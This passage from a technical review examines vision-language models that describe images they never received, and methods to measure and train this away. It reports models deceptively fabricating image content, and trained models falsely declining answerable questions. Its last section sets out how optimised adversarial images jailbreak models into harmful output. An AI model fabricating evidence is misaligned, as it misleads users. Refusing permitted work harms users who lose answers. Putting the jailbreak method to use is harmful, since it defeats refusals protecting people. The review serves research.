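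| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

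The correction lowers these scores by 0.11 to 0.22, but all nine remain well above zero, so the models get a lot of answers from the text.

These figures also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that in every case accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. The figures may come from a separate run or be mislabeled.

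The mirage score measures how many of the questions a model can answer from text, not how much it relies on text when the image is there. A model that can guess "apples" from a question about a kitchen bowl may still use the photograph when it has one. The score therefore doesn't support the conclusion in The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a news report on the study, that images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance.

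### A text-only model beats the radiologists

To test how well a model could answer from text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. They call the resulting model a super-guesser. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the frontier models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

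The comparison is uneven because the super-guesser had been trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's own style. It could learn which answers tend to be correct for particular wordings, and a radiologist would have no reason to know that. The result seriously undermines ReXVQA as a test of vision, but it is weak evidence of how well radiologists or frontier models read X-rays.

### Telling the model to guess

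To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often remove the images and ask a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess and its reasons. Its accuracy was lower in this condition on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five.

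The Mirage study concludes that a model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, using hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it is openly guessing. If so, the usual check for questions that models can answer without an image misses many of them. MMMU-Pro is an example, since its designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

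The practical lesson seems sound, but the evidence that models have two ways of working is limited. It comes from one model and one added instruction. That instruction changed two things at once, since it told the model the image was missing and also asked for reasons. A model may also do worse because the wording is unusual. In another test, telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark the questions came from improved its accuracy without images. That suggests it had learned something about these public datasets in training, which could affect its accuracy under any wording.

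A model's written reasoning does not help much in telling whether it was given an image. Without one, the models often described a picture that would justify their answer, and Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those written with an image. Longer reasoning could in principle weaken grounding, because each new sentence gives the model more of its own text to rely on, but the study provides only indirect evidence about this. Extended reasoning raised accuracy both with and without images, so it helped models use the text as well as any pictures. For GPT-5, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high made no significant difference to accuracy on the datasets where the researchers compared them.

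### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a benchmark-cleaning method called B-Clean. They run every model under comparison without images, delete any question that at least one model answers correctly, and test all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. Optionally, they can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training data, and delete any further questions that model can answer.

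Applied to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, without the optional step, B-Clean deleted 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA. Luck accounts for some of this. If n models each pick at random from k options, the share of questions that at least one gets right is:

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

If three models guess at random, the chance that at least one answers correctly is 49% for a question with five options and 58% for one with four. Real models tend to make similar guesses, which lowers these figures, but B-Clean would still delete many questions from a benchmark that was impossible to answer without images. It also deletes more questions as more models are compared.

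Accuracy on the remaining questions was:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This can be explained by the cleaning, which kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image, so whenever the image didn't change its answer, it was wrong again.

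The MMMU-Pro results are the study's best evidence that these models do use images. No model had answered any of those 428 questions correctly without the picture, but each got at least two-thirds of them right with it. Variation between runs could explain only a few of these correct answers.

Asadi and colleagues also point out that cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, with a gap of about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. These gaps are too small to show that the original rankings were wrong.

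### OpenAI's missing-image test

Developers have known about this failure since at least August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) described a test based on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI removed all the charts and measured how often models gave a deceptive response. The rate was 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

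OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. GPT-5 improved less on other unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, GPT-5's reasoning version declined 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

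The gain on missing charts did not last either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, divides the test according to how strictly the prompt specified the format of the answer:

| Model (reasoning version) | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict output formats, such as a single integer and nothing else. A model that follows such a format can't say that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient.

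GPT-5.2 is the latest model in these results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimate deception on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic. These estimates better reflect everyday use, but the prompts may include few cases of missing images. The GPT-5.4 card also reports that the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for possibly missing information in health conversations.

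OpenAI's 9% rate for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the rate above 60% on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions and instructions, and the Stanford team also ran some models with little or no reasoning. OpenAI's training may also have prepared GPT-5 better for questions about charts than for requests to identify a bird. A low rate on one missing-image test does not guarantee a low rate on another.

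### Benchmarks, models or prompts

People disagree about what these experiments show. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, treats them as evidence of a deep defect in the models. He concludes that jobs needing visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. But the result he opens with, a top rank on a chest X-ray benchmark without images, came from the super-guesser, a text-only model that the researchers built to expose the benchmark's flaws, so it is not evidence about how well models that accept images can interpret them. The MMMU-Pro questions left after cleaning are also evidence against his view.

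The Decoder blames both the benchmarks and the models, because the questions contain clues and the models exploit them. Asadi and colleagues take a similar view. They state that they are not claiming models never use images. They say current tests often can't distinguish seeing from clever inference. They suspect models learn to ignore images because training rewards the right words whether or not the image helped. Other researchers have made this argument mathematically.

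A more charitable reading is that the models were only following their prompts. A question about "this chest X-ray" presupposes an X-ray, and for five of the six benchmarks the instructions also required the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that noticed the missing image had no permitted way to report it. The benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about honesty, because picking the most likely option may be the best response under those rules.

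This defence is much weaker for Phantom-0. Its basic version imposed no answer format, so models could have replied that no picture had arrived, but they usually didn't. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 on OpenAI's test also suggests that training can change the behaviour a great deal. The benchmark results mostly reflect a problem with the benchmarks, but the Phantom-0 results show a fault in the models that some prompts make worse. LLaVA-1.5 showed the same sort of failure when it answered unanswerable questions unless told it could decline.

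### Is a mirage a hallucination?

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their terms, a model hallucinates when it adds false details to its description of a real image, such as a fork that isn't in a photograph of a kitchen. A mirage occurs when the model describes an image it was never given. They add that a mirage need not contain any mistake about the subject, since a model can describe an imaginary X-ray and still choose the correct answer.

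The distinction between mirages and hallucinations is useful for testing, because an accuracy score can't detect mirages that are marked correct. It is less convincing as a claim that they are different kinds of failure. One of the researchers' examples of hallucination is an invented citation, which refers to a document that doesn't exist, much as a mirage refers to a nonexistent picture. OpenAI describes models as hallucinating answers when an image is missing, and classifies the results as deception. Whether the model invents a citation or describes a missing image, it makes a claim without evidence and doesn't warn the user.

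The distinction is also hard to make when an image is present. A model could receive a photograph, ignore it, and answer exactly as it would have without one. It would be right to assume it had an image, but it would produce its answer the same way it produces a mirage.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. They called it "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when run without the image, said it could not see one.

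Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict these labels from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the image and the response. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they had another model reword each question four times. They kept cases where some wordings produced a mirage-like response and others did not, so each pair of examples had the same image and nearly the same question.

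On VQA-RAD, the basic probes were 75.0% accurate for Ovis and 72.0% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the responses was 61.9% and 59.1% accurate, so the activations seem to contain some information that the words do not. The margin was much smaller in other cases, such as Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the probe scored 68.0% and the word classifier 66.7%.

Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did far better, reaching 97.4% on VQA-RAD for Ovis. The score is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image. If a model writes that it cannot see a picture in one run and describes a lung in the other, its activations are bound to differ.

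Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, which they call textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question and disregards the picture. In the other, which they call a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. They estimate how much the text gives away with a measure called the Prior Harnessing Index:

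PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means that the question's wording makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where questions are short and contain few clues to the answer. An automatic labeller also classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirage-like responses as requiring the image for a person to answer, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images and that the other two benchmarks mix both kinds, which would make them harder for a single probe to separate.

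If that were right, probes trained only on questions that need an image should have done better on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. They scored 58.0% on such questions, no better than probes trained on questions that don't need one. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may need images for different things. They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projector, so any spurious image would have to form in the backbone.

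The labels are another weakness. A model may guess "apples" without the photograph and then correctly identify apples when given it. Because the responses are similar, they would count as mirage-like, even though the second was grounded in the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their evidence correlational. They suggest that removing textual clues from training data would not stop spurious images, but this depends on a distinction they present as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean altering the activations and checking whether the model's answers change.

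## Training data that rewards using the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that training a model on more questions about images need not make it rely on the images, because a model that ignores them can do almost as well in training as one that uses them.

### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. With the image, the average penalty can fall as low as H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the question Q and the image V are known. A model that uses only the question can get no lower than H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

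H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

If every answer is yes or no and the image always determines it, a model that uses the image can reduce its penalty to zero, while one that ignores it can reach only the uncertainty that the text leaves. That minimum is 1 bit per question when the text makes one answer 50% likely, 0.47 bits at 90%, and only 0.08 bits at 99%. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change these figures.

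The training loss still favours the model that uses the image, but the advantage depends on the questions and is sometimes small. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models questions from ten collections, with and without the images. The images raised average accuracy by 77 points on scanned documents and by 1 point on the medical questions in MedXpertQA-MM. Accuracy doesn't measure I(A; V | Q) directly, but the range suggests that choosing questions well matters more than collecting many.

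Their second point is that ordinary training sets contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so training never corrects a model's answers in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose, but do not demonstrate, that the model then answers about the image that would most likely accompany the question. OpenAI, however, trained GPT-5 on some requests with the images removed.

Ordinary training data can even make the problem worse. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on questions with the correct images only. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but when they showed it blank or wrong images, the share of questions it answered as if the image fitted rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The format of the training answers may explain much of this increase. Most of the answers were very short, and instructing the original model to answer directly raised that share to 89.9%.

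### Instructions about things that are not there

A related gap in early instruction data was that it contained almost no questions about something false. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) attributes models' habit of answering "yes" to this gap and introduces LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions, to correct it. A text-only GPT-4 wrote the instructions from detailed human descriptions of each image, typically covering 21 regions, and kept its answers under 30 words to limit made-up details.

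Some of the instructions contain a deliberate mistake. For the bowl of red apples, one might ask about a dog beside the bowl when there is no dog, and another might call the apples green. A third kind changes a fact in the caption, such as the name of a person or an event. In each case the correct answer rejects the mistake. Ten experts checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so many of the 400,000 are probably wrong.

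After training on this data, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on POPE rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were adversarial, meaning objects that usually accompany what is in the picture. The model had mostly learned to reject implausible objects. On MME, a broader test with yes-or-no questions, its accuracy rose from 62% to 69% where the answer was "yes" and from 55% to 78% where it was "no", so it had not simply switched to saying "no".

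The balance between accurate and false instructions in the training data matters. A model trained only on accurate instructions rejected fewer than 10% of the false ones, and a model trained only on false instructions accepted 10% of the accurate ones. A model trained on equal numbers of each correctly handled 92% of the accurate instructions and more than 80% of the false ones.

### Human preferences and a better-informed reward

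Instruction data shows a model good answers but doesn't penalise its own bad ones. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) addressed this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model called LLaVA-RLHF. They paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers and choose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they were equal on that.

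The researchers then trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, by minimising

−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. They next trained the VLM to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The first attempts failed because the reward model was itself a VLM with weak vision and often missed hallucinations. Training against it produced longer answers that scored well but were no more accurate. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model five human-written captions of each image so that it could check claims against text. They also added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

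MMHal-Bench tests models with 96 open questions, and GPT-4 grades each response against a human answer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after the ordinary version and 2.1 after the version with the extra facts. GPT-4V later scored 3.5 on the same test. On LLaVA-Bench, which measures general quality, the same three versions of the model scored 86.3, 93.4 and 94.1. Ordinary preference training had therefore made the answers more appealing without reducing hallucination. The improvement to 2.1 is modest, and because the captions and penalties were added together, we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

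### Correcting the exact words

People find it hard to rank two long descriptions when each has different mistakes, and a ranking doesn't identify the mistakes. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong parts of an answer. The annotators corrected 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin. The answers averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

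Each original and its correction form a preference pair. Yu and colleagues trained on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For an image and prompt x, a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant, which they set to 0.5. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.41.

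Ordinary DPO computes log π(y | x) by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so a corrected word counts no more than any other. RLHF-V replaces the sum with a weighted average:

log π(y | x) = (1/N) × [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which keeps an answer's length alone from changing its score. With γ set to 5, two corrected tokens in a 20-token answer receive 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

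The abstract reports that 1,400 examples cut hallucination by 34.8%, but that figure covers only errors about objects. It comes from a human evaluation of 146 answers, in which the researchers also tested partial versions of the method:

| Training | Answers with object errors | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 questions only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
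| VQAv2 questions and ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| VQAv2 questions and segment-weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |

Hallucinations of all kinds fell by 26% in relative terms. Half of that fall came from VQAv2, an existing set of human-labelled questions about images that is separate from the 1,400, but the corrections seem responsible for the whole fall in object errors. Giving corrected words extra weight made a difference of about three answers out of 146, too few to show that it helps.

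Corrections appear to be a good use of annotators' time. Trained on only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V still invented objects that suit a scene. They measured how often models invented objects common in kitchens, living rooms, bathrooms and streets, both in general and in the matching scene. The average rate rose from 21.8% in general to 31.0% in the matching scene for LLaVA-1.5, and from 3.9% to 5.6% for RLHF-V. Both are relative increases of about 43%, although Yu and colleagues stress that RLHF-V's increase is much smaller in percentage points. RLHF-V invents far fewer objects than LLaVA-1.5, but the scene seems to influence which ones it invents just as much.

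### Feedback from other models

Corrections of one model's mistakes may not suit another model. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 on the RLHF-V corrections and found that 28.5% of its image descriptions still contained an invented object. When they used the same prompts but built the training pairs from LLaVA-1.5's own answers, the figure was 10.1%.

The method replaces human annotators with an open model. LLaVA-1.5 answers each prompt several times. A language model splits every answer into single claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. A second VLM answers these questions from the image. In each pair of answers, the one with fewer rejected claims counts as the better one. The process runs for four rounds with 4,000 prompts each, and the newly trained model writes the next round's answers.

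Checking one claim at a time is much easier for a model than grading a whole answer. People agreed with the ranking in 96.7% of the answer pairs built from claim-by-claim checks, compared with 66.7% of those built from overall scores. Using human-written text as the better answer made the results worse, possibly because the model learned differences in style as well as accuracy.

After four rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. The share of answers that people judged to contain any hallucination fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%. Another model, OmniLMM, improved even when it checked its own claims. Its overall rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%. A model can evidently reject some of its own claims when asked about them directly, so not all of its hallucinations result from poor vision.

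Later methods make the pairs with fewer resources. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) has the model add mistakes to its own answers and uses the altered versions as the worse ones. Training on its larger dataset of 130,000 pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate of descriptions with invented objects by 27.8 points. That is less than RLAIF-V's 44-point reduction, but the method needs neither human labels nor a second model to check claims.

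### Fewer claims or better vision

A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning less. Sun and colleagues warned in 2023 that short or evasive answers could score well on MMHal-Bench. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) tests this by taking a model without preference training and stopping its descriptions early. This alone reproduced most of the drop in CHAIRᵢ, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, seen in three preference-trained models. Those three models also mentioned far fewer of the objects actually present, and making them write more added few new ones. Some of the improvement remained when models were compared at the same number of real objects mentioned, and only that part is clearly a gain in accuracy.

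RLAIF-V has some protection against this, because its better and worse answers differ in length by less than a word on average. But its score counts only wrong claims, so a vague answer can score higher than a detailed one of the same length. Yes-or-no questions offer a partial check, since a model can't improve on them by saying less. On AMBER, a benchmark with many such questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose only from 73.5% to 76.8%, while invented objects in its descriptions fell by four-fifths, so most of the change was in what the model mentioned.

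That is still useful, because an honest assistant should leave out details it is unsure of, but it becomes harmful when the assistant also leaves out real objects. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) also finds that preference training can reduce coverage, and describes more cautious answers as a plausible but unproven explanation.

DPO can also teach a model to prefer the better answer without using the image. This can happen if the better answer in most pairs is recognisable from its wording, perhaps because it is more cautious. *mDPO* (2024) calls this an unconditional preference. In its examples, a model trained with ordinary DPO accepts a false description in the question, while one trained so that its preference depends on the image identifies the mistake.

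### Teaching a model to decline

None of these datasets shows a model what to do when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, adds such cases. Each training question appears in four versions. For a question about the bowl of apples, they would be:

- the correct photograph, with the normal answer
- a black image, with a reply that the image is blank
- a different photograph from the same domain, such as another kitchen, with a reply that it does not show what the question asks about
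- an image from another domain, such as an X-ray, with that same reply.

The training set has 3,000 questions, and so 12,000 examples, from ten domains that include chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames.

The first stage of training changes only the projector, rewarding it for making the correct set of images, out of five candidates, the closest match to the question. The second stage freezes the projector and uses the four versions to train small matrices added to the backbone.

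The theory behind the first stage uses a slightly different comparison, based on how much each image raises the probability of the correct answer:

advantage(image) = log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question, no image)

The loss is −log of the correct image's share of the sum of exp(advantage) over all K candidate images. A model that ignores images gives each candidate the same advantage, so the correct one's share is 1/K and the loss stays at log K. Any use of the image that favours the correct candidate lowers the loss. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores images cannot minimise the combined loss if the images carry some information. But when they trained with this exact loss, mirages stayed near their original level. The proof doesn't cover the version they adopted, which compares questions and images without using any answers.

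The researchers tested TIDE on 1,000 new questions, again in four versions, with ten open models. They trained some models more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, using captions of the images that each model had received. When the image was blank or wrong, the models answered as if it were suitable 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The rate fell in all 15 runs. The researchers had already looked at 712 of the test questions during earlier work, but the other 288 gave similar results. The judge tended to overcount mirages, but by human judgment, one model's rate also fell, from 39.4% to 11.8%.

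The remaining errors are mostly on wrong images from the same domain. Averaged over four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from other domains, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same domain. People also found these cases the hardest to label. These errors matter a great deal in medicine, where a likely mistake is attaching another patient's X-ray. Chest X-rays were among the domains with the most remaining errors.

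To find out which data was responsible, the researchers retrained the second stage alone with different examples and tested it on a separate set of 500 questions:

| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, same domain | Mirages, other domain | Declined with the correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
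| Correct and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

Training on blank images taught the model to recognise only blank images. LRV-Instruction, which teaches a model to reject false statements about a suitable image, didn't help with unsuitable ones. Using all four versions in the second stage alone worked about as well as the full method, while the first stage alone raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The counterfactual examples therefore account for most of the improvement, and the theoretical argument for the first stage explains little of it.

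The training carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left one domain out of training and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training included every domain. On MMStar, a benchmark that TIDE had not used, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed about the same. But results did not improve on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what an image shows. TIDE taught the models to notice unsuitable images, with little sign that they read suitable ones any better. The researchers also used only complete pictures as the wrong images, so the results may not extend to cases such as a photograph that cuts off the relevant part.

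### What declining costs the user

The drawback of this training is false abstention, in which the model declines to answer even though the image supports an answer. Across the four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false abstention rate after training ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of questions when given the correct image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

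On average, training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate by 35.6 points but raised its false abstention rate by 12.2 points, from 2.6% to 14.8%. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions arrive with a blank or wrong image, in the same proportions as in the test. The trained model would avoid about 36 mirages and wrongly decline about 1,200 more questions, or 34 for every mirage avoided. A hospital might accept this if staff only had to attach the scan again, but these questions already had the correct image, so that would probably not help.

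Some of those refusals did little harm, because the model would have answered wrongly anyway. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on correct images was 47.0% before training and between 45.7% and 52.6% afterwards. This comparison makes TIDE look slightly better than it is, because fine-tuning also taught the model the expected style of answer. In the retraining experiment, the model scored 51.8% after training on all four versions, 4.4 points lower than the 56.2% it scored after training on correct images only.

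Developers can adjust the balance between false abstention and mirages after training by making the first word of the refusal less likely. For one seed, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Two seeds with very different refusal rates had similar mirage rates once the researchers matched their false abstention. The two models could apparently tell suitable images from unsuitable ones about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they refused.

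Simpler remedies can also reduce mirages. Telling the original model to abstain when necessary lowered the mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then declined 38.0% of questions with the correct image. A separate program that checks whether the image matches the question had a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false abstention rate of 25.8%. Those rates were about as good as TIDE's on this model, but accuracy on correct images was 38.4% with the separate check and 45.4% with TIDE. On most of the other models, TIDE also had fewer mirages than the separate check at the same rate of false abstention.

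## Images optimised to override refusals

The failures described so far happen without an attacker. Two research groups showed that an attacker can also compute an image that makes a VLM write things it was trained to avoid. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found a single image that worked with many different harmful requests. Shortly afterwards, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared image attacks with the text attacks of the time. The models in both studies are long out of date, but the questions the studies raised about how models learn to refuse are still open.

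### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker takes a starting image x and one or more outputs y₁, y₂, … that the model should produce, and looks for a change δ that makes those outputs as likely as possible:

maximise Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x + δ, question), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Training a VLM involves much the same calculation, but training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The chain rule gives the direction of each step:

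gradient for the pixels = Eᵀ Pᵀ b

The vector b is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image tokens, and P and E are the matrices of derivatives for the projector and the encoder. The calculation runs backwards through the backbone, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. Freezing the encoder during training, as LLaVA's developers did, does not protect the model, because the attacker needs only the encoder's derivatives.

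Carlini and colleagues optimised each image to make the model begin its reply to an ordinary conversation with one short toxic phrase. Qi and colleagues optimised an image to make the model produce any of a set of sentences, and gave it no question to answer.

### Text attacks that failed and image attacks that didn't

Carlini and colleagues first tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which search for tokens to add to a user's message. They allowed 30 added tokens and counted an attack as successful if a chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the reply. On Vicuna, success rates ranged from 0% to 8%.

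The researchers suspected that the attacks often failed on Vicuna because they were weak, not because alignment training had made the model robust. To check, they used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce a particular rare token. They then tested whether the attacks could find any input with the same effect. Although a solution always existed, ARCA found one in only 11% of cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, and GBDA did worse. The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness.

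Carlini and colleagues' image attacks succeeded every time on all four systems: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started from random noise and set no effective limit on how much the image could change. The average change, measured by ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, although the other systems' averages are only three to five times larger.

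An attack counted as successful if the model produced a toxic word, which is a weak test. In a few of the text attacks, Vicuna passed it by swearing and then saying it was joking. The comparison also can't show whether the image attack did better because it used images or because it searched more effectively, since it had gradients to follow and the text attacks were shown to be bad at finding solutions. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this and conjectured that better text attacks would also work. Optimised text strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard later confirmed the conjecture.

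### One image, many requests

Qi and colleagues used 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. They optimised an image to make these sentences likely, starting either from a photograph of a panda, with ε set to 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255, or from noise with no limit. They then paired the finished image with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each, and judged by hand whether the model had complied. These are the compliance rates for the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, which has Vicuna as its backbone:

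| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimised image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
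| Optimised text, no limit | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The two middle columns are surprising because the 66 sentences were insults and expressions of hostility, yet the image also made the model far more likely to write disinformation and help with crimes.

However, MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests in those two columns even when shown an ordinary picture of a panda. The last column is also less reliable, because its percentages fit a category of just three requests, or 30 answers. The drop between 32/255 and 64/255 therefore probably means little.

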